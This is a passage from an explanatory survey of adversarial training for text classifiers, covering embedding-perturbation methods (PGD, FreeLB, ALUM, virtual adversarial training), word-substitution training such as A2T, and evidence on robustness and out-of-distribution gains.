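The subtracted term depends on the size of the weights, so it penalises sensitivity to core and spurious features alike and can remove the wrong one. Suppose a core feature takes the values +0.5 and −0.5 and always matches the label, while a spurious feature takes the values +2 and −2 and matches it 95% of the time. With an L∞ limit of ε = 0.6, a unit of weight on the core feature adds 0.5 to each margin and subtracts 0.6, so training drives that weight to zero. A unit of weight on the spurious feature adds 2 to most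 margins and subtracts the same 0.6. The adversarially trained classifier therefore uses only the spurious feature and gets 5% of the training examples wrong, although the core feature would have classified all of them correctly. If the two features swapped scales, the same training would discard the spurious one.

A linear approximation of the loss gives a similar result for a neural network. The worst loss within the radius is about ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖\*, where g is the gradient of the loss at x, so training penalises a steep loss around each example, whichever feature makes it steep.

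### Several steps: PGD and FreeLB

The straight-line approximation gets worse as ε grows, because the gradient changes along the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (In this setting it climbs the loss, despite the name.) With step size α and the L2 norm, each step is

δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖₂)

where Π, the projection, shrinks δ back to length ε if it has become longer. Continue the example with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.3, starting from zero. The gradient (3, 4) gives δ = (0.18, 0.24). If the gradient at the new point is (4, 3), the next step leads to (0.42, 0.42), which has length 0.59, and the projection shrinks it to (0.35, 0.35).

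PGD is expensive. K steps take K forward and backward passes through the network, and the parameters then need another pass for their own update. Zhu and colleagues noticed that most of this work goes to waste, because each backward pass can also provide the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. Their algorithm, FreeLB, keeps those gradients and averages them:

```
for each batch of embedded texts x with labels y:
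    δ ← small random noise
    G ← 0
    repeat K times:
        compute the loss on x + δ                  (forward pass)
        compute g_θ, its gradient for the parameters,
            and g_δ, its gradient for δ            (one backward pass)
        G ← G + g_θ / K
        δ ← δ + α · g_δ / ‖g_δ‖
        if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖
    θ ← θ − (learning rate) · G
```

FreeAT, an earlier method, updates the parameters after every step, so each perturbation is based on parameters that have already changed. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters once, after the last step.

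FreeLB trains on K versions of each text at different distances from the original, whereas PGD trains on one. But FreeLB's search is very short when K is small. FreeLB doesn't use the perturbation from the last step, so with K = 2, the setting for four of the eight main tasks, the network trains once on random noise and once on a perturbation updated by a single gradient step.

### Penalising a change in prediction

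The methods so far use the correct label to decide which perturbation is harmful. *Virtual adversarial training* looks instead for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's own prediction, whatever the correct label is. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before and after:

KL = Σₖ pₖ(x) log [pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + δ)]

The divergence is zero if a perturbation leaves the label probabilities unchanged, and about 0.12 if it moves the probabilities for two labels from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3). Training adds the largest divergence within the radius to the ordinary loss, which favours predictions that vary smoothly around each text.

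The divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the search. Miyato and colleagues therefore added a small random vector first, took the gradient at that point, and used its direction for the full perturbation.

The penalty needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues applied it to 50,000 unlabelled film reviews as well as the labelled ones. The error rate on IMDB fell to 5.91%, the lowest of any method in their comparison. Some of that reduction came from the extra data. Random noise applied to both labelled and unlabelled reviews gave an error rate of 6.78%, achieving about two fifths of the reduction from standard training.

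The penalty also does not correct a classifier that is confidently wrong about a text and about everything near it, because the divergence is then zero. Only the ordinary loss can correct such a mistake, and it cannot be computed for unlabelled text.

SMART, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2019, applied this kind of penalty to the fine-tuning of pretrained models. It also had a term based on the Bregman proximal point method, which holds each updated model close to earlier versions. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, found that term costly and largely unnecessary if one begins with standard training and adds the smoothness penalty later. Their simpler algorithm, ALUM, does the following for each example:

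1. Draw a small random perturbation from a normal distribution.
2. Take one gradient step that increases the difference between the predictions with and without the perturbation.
3. Clip every entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε, which is the L∞ limit.
4. Minimise the ordinary loss plus α times the remaining difference in predictions. (This α is the weight of the penalty, not a step size.)

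ALUM works in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and in pretraining it helps that the penalty doesn't use labels. In masked language modelling, the "correct" answer is the word that happened to be in the text, although several others would often fit. Choosing a perturbation to make that one word less likely means treating the alternatives as errors. Liu and colleagues found that the label-free penalty worked better when labels may be noisy in this way, and they weighted it ten times as heavily in pretraining (α = 10) as in fine-tuning (α = 1).

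### Settings and cost

How large a perturbation can be depends on both ε and the norm. An L∞ limit of ε on a perturbation with N entries allows an L2 length of up to ε√N. BERT's smaller version uses 768 numbers per word piece, so a text of 100 pieces has 76,800 entries, and √N is about 277. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 when pretraining BERT, which allows an L2 length of up to about 0.003 for such a text. Zhu and colleagues used the L2 norm and set ε between 0.15 and 0.6 for most tasks.

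The L2 methods above limit the total perturbation of a text, so a long text has less perturbation per word than a short one. Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5 worked very well on IMDB. They had rescaled the embeddings so that each entry had a variance of 1, which gives an average review an L2 norm of about 250, so the perturbation was only about 2% of the input's norm.

Rescaling the embeddings prevents a network from making any fixed ε harmless by learning very large embeddings. Without it, a network could double all its embeddings and halve the weights applied to them, which would leave its predictions unchanged but halve the effect of the perturbation. Rescaling hardly affected standard training (7.33% error without it, 7.39% with it). Zhu and colleagues did not rescale the embeddings when fine-tuning pretrained models.

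FreeLB also starts the perturbation from random noise, drawing each entry uniformly between −ε/√N and ε/√N. This noise has a length of about 0.58ε, so the perturbation can reach the limit of ε even when the steps' combined length is less than ε.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, complicates the search. If the parts switched off change at each step, each step is computed on a different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off throughout the search for each example. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, the median score over five runs was 67.6 with standard training, 69.3 with FreeLB and changing dropout, and 71.1 with FreeLB and fixed dropout. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, the scores were 85.6, 87.1 and 88.1, but the difference between the two FreeLB scores is smaller than the standard deviation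 between runs.

The table counts the passes through the network for one update of the parameters.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 |
| Single gradient step | 2 | 2 |
| PGD with K steps | K + 1 | K + 1 |
| FreeLB with K steps | K | K |
| ALUM with one step | 3 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues found that an ALUM training step takes about 1.5 times as long as a standard one. FreeLB usually uses two or three steps, so it needs two or three times as many passes as standard training. Only training requires this extra computation, and the finished classifier is the same size and speed as one trained normally.

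### Signs of failure

A network may learn to resist the short search used in training and still have a worse perturbation close by, so it should be tested with a much longer search. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD for 2,000 steps on development examples that all their models classified correctly. On CoLA, the median rise in loss was 0.0006 with standard training, 0.0128 with PGD training and 0.0001 with FreeLB. PGD training had made the network less stable around these examples, with a rise about twenty times that of standard training. Its loss on the unperturbed examples was also much higher, at 0.044 against 0.0005.

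Greater stability did not always come with higher accuracy. The unstable PGD model scored slightly higher on CoLA than the model with standard training (70.8 against 69.9). On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, FreeLB cut the median rise in loss by about two thirds, but the accuracy of the models in this comparison fell from 91.7% to 91.2%. Zhu and colleagues describe the robustness results as consistent with the development scores, but this is true for FreeLB on only two of the three tasks.

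Too strong a penalty lowers accuracy on ordinary text. On the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, which has about 9,600 short labelled training snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the much larger set of unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, so the network learned to keep its predictions stable at the expense of accuracy.

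A network can still overfit under adversarial training, which uses only labelled examples. On IMDB, the network eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, so it helps to track the loss under perturbation on held-out text as well as on the training set.

One run in five did not converge with PGD on one GLUE task and with FreeAT on another. Zhu and colleagues note that fine-tuning RoBERTa can be very unstable even without perturbations, so a single failed run does not show that the method is at fault.

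### Gains on familiar text, 2016 to 2020

The early results all come from test data much like the training data. Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word and was common before BERT. Besides the IMDB results, they lowered the error rate on Amazon electronics reviews from 6.24% to 5.61% with adversarial training, and to 5.40% by combining it with virtual adversarial training. The same combination lowered the error rate on a news-topic dataset from 7.40% to 6.97%.

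Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. Pretraining had placed *good* and *bad* close together because they appear in similar sentences, and after standard training *bad* was the third-nearest word to *good*. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth-nearest. When words with opposite meanings are close, a small perturbation can turn one into the other, so adversarial training pushes them apart.

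With FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues raised BERT's test score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven models combined for each task. The gains looked larger on the development sets. On CoLA, FreeLB scored 3.6 points above standard training on the development set, but on the test set the combined models scored only 0.2 above the earlier RoBERTa entry. These comparisons use different set-ups, but some of the development gain probably came from picking the best ε, step size and number of steps for each task.

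For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues also gave standard training more time. They pretrained one BERT model for 1 million steps, another for 1.6 million, and a third for 1 million with ALUM in the second half. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8% on MultiNLI evaluation examples from the same genres as the training data. Longer training therefore accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.3-point gain. If anything, this overstates the effect of training time, because each ALUM step took 1.5 times as long as a standard step, making the ALUM run about as long as 1.25 million standard steps. The larger version of RoBERTa improved only from 90.2% to 90.3% with further standard pretraining, but reached 90.9% with ALUM.

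These results surprised people who knew adversarial training from image recognition, where it can lower accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 15 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that researchers usually choose ε for accuracy on ordinary examples when working with text, but to withstand an attack when working with images. A small radius that improves accuracy may offer little protection against attacks.

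### Embedding perturbations in 2026

Recent work has moved to larger models and newer tasks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that give a text a score instead of a label. A *retriever* finds passages relevant to a query in a large collection, a *reranker* puts the best of them in order, and a *reward model* rates a chatbot's responses. Training these models is still a form of classification. The reward model, for example, is given two responses to the same prompt and learns to assign a higher probability to the one people preferred.

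Tamber and colleagues trained a BERT-sized retriever, a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. For each model, they started from a random perturbation within an L2 ball, took one gradient step, and minimised the sum of the original and perturbed losses. They then attacked the trained models with crude edits, such as swapping characters and deleting words, until an irrelevant or rejected text got the top score or they reached 512 edits. They counted each failed attack as 512 edits. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and checked whether its score went up. Each cell gives the result without adversarial training, then with it.

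| | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on development data | 0.879 → 0.860 | 0.660 → 0.630 | 0.184 → 0.174 |
| Average benchmark score | 57.0 → 58.1 | 61.5 → 62.2 | 63.3 → 63.3 |
| Average number of crude edits needed | 63 → 80 | 122 → 168 | 98 → 148 |
| Success rate of inserted sentences | 31.2% → 28.2% | 21.1% → 20.1% | 2.3% → 2.0% |

The lower development loss is weak evidence, because Tamber and colleagues chose the value of ε that minimised it. The benchmark scores, which are better evidence, rose modestly for two models and did not rise for the third. So adversarial training still slightly improves ordinary accuracy in some newer models, as it did in BERT's time, but not in all of them.

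The protection against attack was also limited. The edits took longer to work but still succeeded at least 89% of the time against all three models. Tamber and colleagues add that smaller attack budgets would have made the models look much safer than they are.

Increasing model size does not replace this kind of training. Inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased across three existing reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, none of the three was adversarially trained.

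Other researchers test stability under random noise. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) trained RoBERTa on film reviews with noisy embeddings and required the loss to fall by a set fraction from each layer to the next. With this constraint, accuracy declined more slowly as the noise grew beyond its training level, with almost no overhead. The procedure doesn't search for harmful perturbations, so it isn't adversarial training, and resisting random noise is much easier than resisting the worst perturbation of the same size.

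Adversarial training on word embeddings is limited as a defense against inserted sentences, because it only shifts the embeddings of existing words within a small radius and never adds new words. When Tamber and colleagues trained on inserted sentences directly, the success rate of that attack fell to 10.2% for the retriever, 0.2% for the reranker and 0.03% for the reward model.

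## Adversarial training on reworded text

Adversarial training can also replace words or characters in the text instead of shifting their embeddings. People can read the altered texts, unlike perturbed embeddings, but harmful changes are much harder to find. If each of m words has n possible substitutes, the text has (n + 1)^m versions. For 50 words with 20 substitutes each, that is about 10^66.

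### The training loop

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search cheap enough to repeat throughout training. Their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + α ℓ(θ; A(xᵢ), yᵢ)]

where A(xᵢ) is an altered version of text xᵢ that keeps the label yᵢ, and α is the weight of the altered texts. Yoo and Qi gave the two losses equal weight (α = 1) and left tuning to later work. In practice they altered only a sample of the training texts in each epoch (one pass through the training data).

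1. Train for one epoch on the original texts.
2. For each sampled text, rank the words by the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings. A large gradient means that the prediction depends heavily on that word.
3. Starting with the most important word, propose the 20 nearest words in an embedding space that others had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
4. Reject a substitute if it is a different part of speech, if its embedding is too far from the original word's, or if a small language model rates the new sentence as too different from the old one. At most 10% of the words may change.
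5. Stop when the classifier's prediction flips or after 200 queries to the classifier. If no change works, skip the text and sample another.
6. Train for an epoch on the original and altered texts together, then return to step 2 with the updated classifier. Yoo and Qi did this three times.

The altered texts need to be regenerated during training because the classifier learns to handle the old ones. Methods that perturb embeddings compute new perturbations for every batch, but programs that alter words often need other neural networks, which may not fit in GPU memory alongside the training run. Yoo and Qi therefore generated all the altered texts for each epoch before it began.

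The gradient ranking in step 2 saves the most time. TextFooler, a widely used program from 2019, ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes one pass through the network per word. The gradient ranking takes one forward and one backward pass in total. In a timing test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988.

### A2T's results in 2021

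Yoo and Qi measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a program finds a permitted change that flips the prediction. Training BERT with A2T cut A2T's own success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI. It protected less well against other programs. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB and from 97.5% to 92.2% on SNLI, but rose slightly on Yelp business reviews.

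Altered texts made to fool one classifier are a weak test of another. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that the standard BERT had misclassified after TextFooler altered them, and the A2T-trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler was run against the A2T-trained model itself, it still succeeded 66% of the time.

On ordinary test data, A2T changed BERT's accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.5 points on four datasets. A variant, A2T-MLM, which chooses substitute words using BERT's masked language modelling, lowered accuracy on all four by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Yoo and Qi attribute the drop to the substitutes. A masked language model proposes words that fit the sentence even if they change its meaning, so it could replace *gripping* with *dull* in "the film was gripping".

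### Comparison with augmentation and embedding perturbations

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared seven training methods on BERT. Two of them, SSMBA and back-translation, are forms of *data augmentation*, which adds new versions of the texts once, before training, without looking for versions that raise the loss. SSMBA masks some words and fills the gaps with a language model's predictions, while back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Three other methods, A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, searched for harmful word changes during training. The remaining two perturbed embeddings, one with PGD and the other (LDS) with a penalty on changes in prediction.

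They trained on short film-review snippets (MR) or full reviews (IMDB) and tested on the same source and on Yelp. The attack column gives the average result across four programs that replace words. Each cell lists the result for training on MR first and the result for training on IMDB second.

| Training | Attack success (%) | Accuracy, same source (%) | Accuracy, Yelp (%) | Training time (minutes) |
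|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0 / 63.8 | 85.3 / 93.5 | 87.1 / 91.2 | 38 / 79 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 / 61.0 | 85.2 / 93.5 | 87.7 / 91.2 | 46 / 113 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 / 41.6 | 85.0 / 93.4 | 87.8 / 91.5 | 66 / 211 |
| A2T | 56.1 / 59.5 | 83.6 / 92.6 | 83.6 / 90.0 | 449 / 1,601 |
| A2T-MLM | 57.2 / 49.2 | 83.9 / 92.7 | 81.8 / 89.2 | 505 / 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 / 52.6 | 84.6 / 92.6 | 80.4 / 90.0 | 462 / 1,495 |
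| LDS | 61.5 / 71.4 | 86.5 / 93.2 | 81.8 / 92.1 | 64 / 163 |
| PGD | 60.5 / 66.2 | 86.6 / 93.8 | 88.2 / 92.1 | 69 / 158 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on altered words gives the best protection against attack, while training on perturbed embeddings gives the best accuracy. However, back-translation had the lowest attack success rate on IMDB and came within half a point of the lowest on MR, in about a seventh of the time that the word-changing methods took. PGD had the best or equal best accuracy in every column, but LDS, which also perturbs embeddings, lost more than five points on Yelp after training on MR, so the accuracy advantage is clearer for PGD than for embedding perturbations in general.

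All three methods that changed words produced less accurate classifiers than standard training on both kinds of test data, and training took 12 to 20 times as long. Perturbing embeddings only about doubled the training time, but on IMDB it made the classifier easier to attack than standard training did.

These results conflict with Yoo and Qi's. A2T raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 0.5 points in their experiments but lowered it by 0.9 points here. Its protection against its own attack was also much weaker here. It reduced the attack's success rate on IMDB only from 59.5% to 51.1%, while PGD training reduced it to 43.0%. Altinisik and colleagues say they used the settings from the original papers but don't explain the difference. They also report a single figure for each method, with no spread between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. A2T's gains in ordinary accuracy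 look doubtful on this evidence.

Altinisik and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings helps because it makes individual neurons more specialised. They fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech and checked which words most activated the neurons associated with each tag. After PGD training, 60% of the words that most activated the adjective neurons were adjectives, up from 13%. This is weak evidence, though, because the figure for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to zero and each tag's figure is based on 15 words or fewer.

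### When a substitution changes the correct label

Their explanation for why changing words lowered accuracy is more plausible, though they did not test it directly. The altered text keeps its old label even when the new word makes that label wrong. In an example from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, a program replaced *amateurish* with *enthusiastic*, which turned a negative review into a positive one.

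Suppose a training set contains 90 reviews with the word *enthusiastic*, all positive, and the program adds 30 altered reviews that contain the word but keep a negative label. Standard fitting then moves the predicted probability of a positive review, given that word alone, from 100% towards 75%. The program chooses substitutions that change the prediction, so it is especially likely to pick ones that also change the meaning.

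Researchers disagree about how often rewording changes a text's meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, human judges rated altered texts as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the originals, and the average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that judges should instead be asked explicitly whether the change preserves the meaning, because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words but differ in meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) adds that judges who compare two long documents are unlikely to examine the few words that differ.

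An altered text can still be used for training if its meaning changes, as long as its label stays correct. Judges in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) were only 2% less accurate when labelling altered IMDB reviews than when labelling the originals. A long review usually contains plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion, whereas an NLI premise and hypothesis contain much less evidence for their label.

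Wrong labels may also explain why A2T-MLM succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT (81.5% and 76.6% on IMDB), although RoBERTa is usually more accurate. Yoo and Qi suspect that when rewording changed a text's correct label, RoBERTa more often predicted the new label, which was counted as a successful attack. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) instead estimates a "real" success rate, which counts a changed prediction only if readers think the meaning has stayed the same.

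Some researchers check the labels indirectly. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adding altered texts to the training data changed accuracy on ordinary text by between −0.4 and +0.8 points, and infers that most of the labels were still correct. This is weak evidence, because a classifier can learn to ignore small but important changes without losing accuracy there.

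### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A classifier is *over-sensitive* if its prediction changes when the correct label does not. It is *under-sensitive* if its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. Let f(x) be the prediction for text x, O(x) the correct label, and x′ an altered version of a text that the classifier gets right:

- over-sensitive: f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x)
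- under-sensitive: f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Adversarial training penalises only over-sensitivity. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) argue in *Balanced Adversarial Training* that this can make under-sensitivity worse, because distance in the network's representation does not match distance in meaning. Replacing a word with its antonym may move a sentence less than replacing it with a synonym. In that case, if training makes predictions constant over a region large enough to include the synonym, the region includes the antonym too.

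They tested this on MultiNLI and on QQP, a set of Quora question pairs labeled as duplicates or not. One attack replaced any number of words with synonyms. The other replaced a single word with an antonym and succeeded if the prediction did *not* change. For the antonym attack, they used only entailments and contradictions from MultiNLI and duplicates from QQP, since an antonym is unlikely to change the other labels.

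Their main test case was SAFER, a related method that replaces words with random synonyms throughout training instead of searching for harmful ones. They also tested A2T and their own remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training. The remedy makes a version x⁺ of each text with synonyms and a version x⁻ with an antonym, and adds a loss on the distances d between their representations:

max(0, d(x, x⁺) + m − d(x, x⁻))

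The loss is zero only when the antonym version is at least the margin m farther from the original than the synonym version is. With m = 1, distances of 0.2 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version give a loss of 0.9. If training changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.3.

Each cell below gives the percentage success rates of the synonym and antonym attacks, in that order. Lower is better for both. The last row gives results for the version of the remedy that uses the loss above.

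| Training | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | QQP, BERT | QQP, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6 / 57.5 | 30.9 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 44.9 | 18.9 / 40.5 |
| A2T | 21.7 / 56.5 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 13.0 / 42.4 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 4.9 / 46.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 / 34.3 | 27.5 / 33.0 | 15.7 / 16.2 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER shows the trade-off clearly. It cut the synonym attack's success rate by more than two thirds in every case but raised the antonym attack's by 5 to 11 points. BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%, so a standard test would have missed the problem. The evidence of a trade-off is much weaker for A2T. With it, the antonym attack's success rate rose by one or two points for RoBERTa and fell for BERT, by almost nine points on QQP. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms,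 SAFER showed a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MultiNLI.

Balanced training cut the antonym attack's success rate by about 40% on MultiNLI and by about two thirds on QQP, and kept ordinary accuracy within 0.7 points of standard training. However, it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The training also used the same kind of antonym swaps as the test, so the gain may not extend to other changes in meaning. In addition, some swaps don't change the correct label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a premise that begins "the weather is great" and goes on to suggest going out. Changing *great* to *bad* does not affect whether the premise entails "we should have some outdoor activities", so a classifier that keeps its answer is right, but the test counts it as wrong.

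Another remedy is to change the label along with the text. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, turned "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" and relabelled it as negative. They also joined texts from different classes and gave the result a mixed label, such as 60% sport and 40% business. With only 10 original examples per class, the best of these methods raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 64.7% to 79.7%. With 2,500 per class, the gain shrank to 0.9 points. Protection against attack improved for topic classification but not consistently for sentiment. On Yelp, all three attacks tested succeeded more often than they did after standard training.

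### Changes outside the training family

Even with correct labels, training on one kind of change may not prepare a classifier for another. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested this on BERT with a spam dataset of 67,010 text messages. They trained one model on spam altered in all nine ways the study covered and another on spam altered in only two, then compared the models' detection rates on the other seven. Five of the seven were visible edits to letters or words, and two changed how the text was encoded. One of the two kinds used to train the second model was also a visible edit.

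The model with limited training was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the fully trained one on the five visible edits, and slightly ahead on two of them. On the two encoding changes, it was 4.0 and 19.8 points behind. Salman and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adversarial training is "class-bounded".

The gap is small partly because there was little room for improvement. Before any adversarial training, BERT already detected 94% to 97% of spam with the five visible edits. The limited training still cut the average miss rate on these edits from 4.2% to 1.4%, compared with 1.0% after full training, so most of the available gain carried over. On the harder encoding change, the limited training raised detection from 41.3% to 79.7%, compared with 99.5% after full training. This is substantial transfer to another class of change, but a fifth of these messages remained undetected. Even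 this result may overstate the transfer, since one of the two kinds of change in the limited training was, like the encoding change, invisible to readers.

Another weakness of the design is that Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so any alteration in the training data was a sign of spam. After full training, BERT detected eight of the nine kinds of altered spam more reliably than unaltered spam, which is consistent with it having learned this spurious feature, although the model with limited training did not show this pattern. The share of ordinary harmless messages that BERT flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. The study did not test BERT on altered harmless messages, such as a friend's text full of typing errors, where such a feature would do the most damage.

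## What adversarial training gains on shifted data

Adversarial training makes a classifier's predictions more stable close to its training examples, but text from a new source is usually not close to them. Three studies from 2021 to 2023 perturbed embeddings during training and tested the classifiers on other datasets. Average accuracy on those datasets ranged from 1.2 percentage points lower to 2.1 points higher than with standard training, depending on the study and the task. Some gains were larger on text that people or programs had created to fool a classifier.

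One theoretical analysis guarantees that adversarial training helps when the shift is small, but another shows that it can make a model rely more on spurious features.

### A guarantee for small shifts

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, make the case for transfer. They use a version of the Wasserstein distance in which two distributions are within r of each other if one can turn the first into the second without moving any example by more than r. For a training distribution P, they prove that

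max over Q within r of P of E_Q[ℓ(x)] = E_P[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ)]

where E_P is the average over examples drawn from P. Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, except that it averages over n training examples instead of all of P. A classifier with a low loss under every perturbation of size r therefore has a low loss on every distribution within r.

A second result allows for the limited number of examples. Suppose perturbations of up to 2r change the loss on the training examples by at most η on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − q, the average loss on any distribution within r exceeds the training loss by at most

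η + M √([(2d)^(1 + 2D/r²) log 2 + 2 log(1/q)] / n)

Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of entries in the input, and D is the largest distance between two inputs.

The second term is far too large to be useful for text. No loss can exceed M, so the term is uninformative once it does. The smaller BERT represents a text of 100 word pieces with 76,800 entries. At that size, the term would exceed M with fewer than about 106,000 training examples, even if the exponent were 1, its lower limit. With D = 1 and r = 0.1, the exponent is 201, and no realistic amount of data would bring the term below M.

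Yi and colleagues note that their bounds do not apply to distributions far from the training data, such as cartoons for a classifier trained on photographs. Most new text is similarly far away, because it contains different words and the perturbations used in practice are usually too small to turn one word's embedding into another's. The theorem gives reason to expect some benefit when inputs change slightly, but it can't explain a gain on reviews from another website.

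### Gains between similar datasets

Yi and colleagues also tested the smaller BERT on text, with perturbations of the embeddings under an L2 or L∞ limit. The table gives percentage accuracy on data from a different source or genre.

| Trained on | Tested on | Standard | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film-review snippets) | IMDB | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
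| MultiNLI, telephone conversations | MultiNLI, letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| MultiNLI, telephone conversations | MultiNLI, face-to-face conversations | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Adversarial training improved all four results by 1.1 to 2.0 points, while accuracy on the training source changed by at most about half a point.

Results were less consistent on rating how similar two sentences are, scored by correlation with human ratings. Compared with standard training, adversarial training with the L∞ limit raised the score from 62.1 to 67.7 when models trained on headlines were tested on other news sentences, but lowered it from 84.1 to 83.1 when models trained on video captions were tested on image captions.

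Yi and colleagues judge the methods partly by the gap between scores on familiar and shifted data, which can be misleading. In the caption test, the L∞ limit narrowed the gap from 14.4 to 13.5 points, but only because the score on familiar data fell by more than the score on shifted data. They also report a single figure for each setting, without the spread between runs.

The shifts were mild. With standard training, BERT lost only 0.6 to 1.5 points between MultiNLI genres. The two sentiment datasets both contain film reviews, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticise this popular pairing for that reason in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They averaged each dataset's sentence representations and found that the averages for IMDB and SST (the source of SST-2) had a similarity of 85 out of 100, compared with 25 for Amazon product reviews and tweets.

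### How adversarial training can favour a spurious feature

The case against transfer comes from Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They analysed linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The core features determine the target, apart from random noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. For weights w, the average squared error under the worst perturbation of size ε is

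σ² + 1.6 ε σ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

where σ² is the average squared error without a perturbation, 1.6 is a rounded constant, and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, which also appeared in the penalty on a linear classifier. Training therefore favours weights with a small dual norm, and spurious features can help to make it smaller.

Suppose a spurious feature always equals the core feature in the training data. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as putting ½ on each. Splitting the weight lowers the dual norm from 1 to 0.71 if the perturbation is limited by its L2 norm, and to 0.5 if it is limited by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. With an L∞ limit, the dual norm stays at 1.

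Moayeri and colleagues explain this by how each norm limits the attacker's changes. Under an L1 or L2 limit, the attacker has to split a fixed budget across all the features the model uses, so using more features protects the model. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so using more features gives no protection.

Scale matters under the L∞ limit. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the dual norm drops to ⅓. Their conditions are therefore:

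- With an L1 or L2 limit, adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features whatever their scale.
- With an L∞ limit, it does so only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the core features.

They checked this by solving the regression numerically with two core and three spurious features, then adding noise that broke the spurious correlations. The model given all five features was consistently more vulnerable to this shift than one given only the core features.

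### An example with two features

A small invented example shows the effect in a classifier. The core feature is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The spurious feature is +3 or −3 and indicates the correct class 90% of the time.

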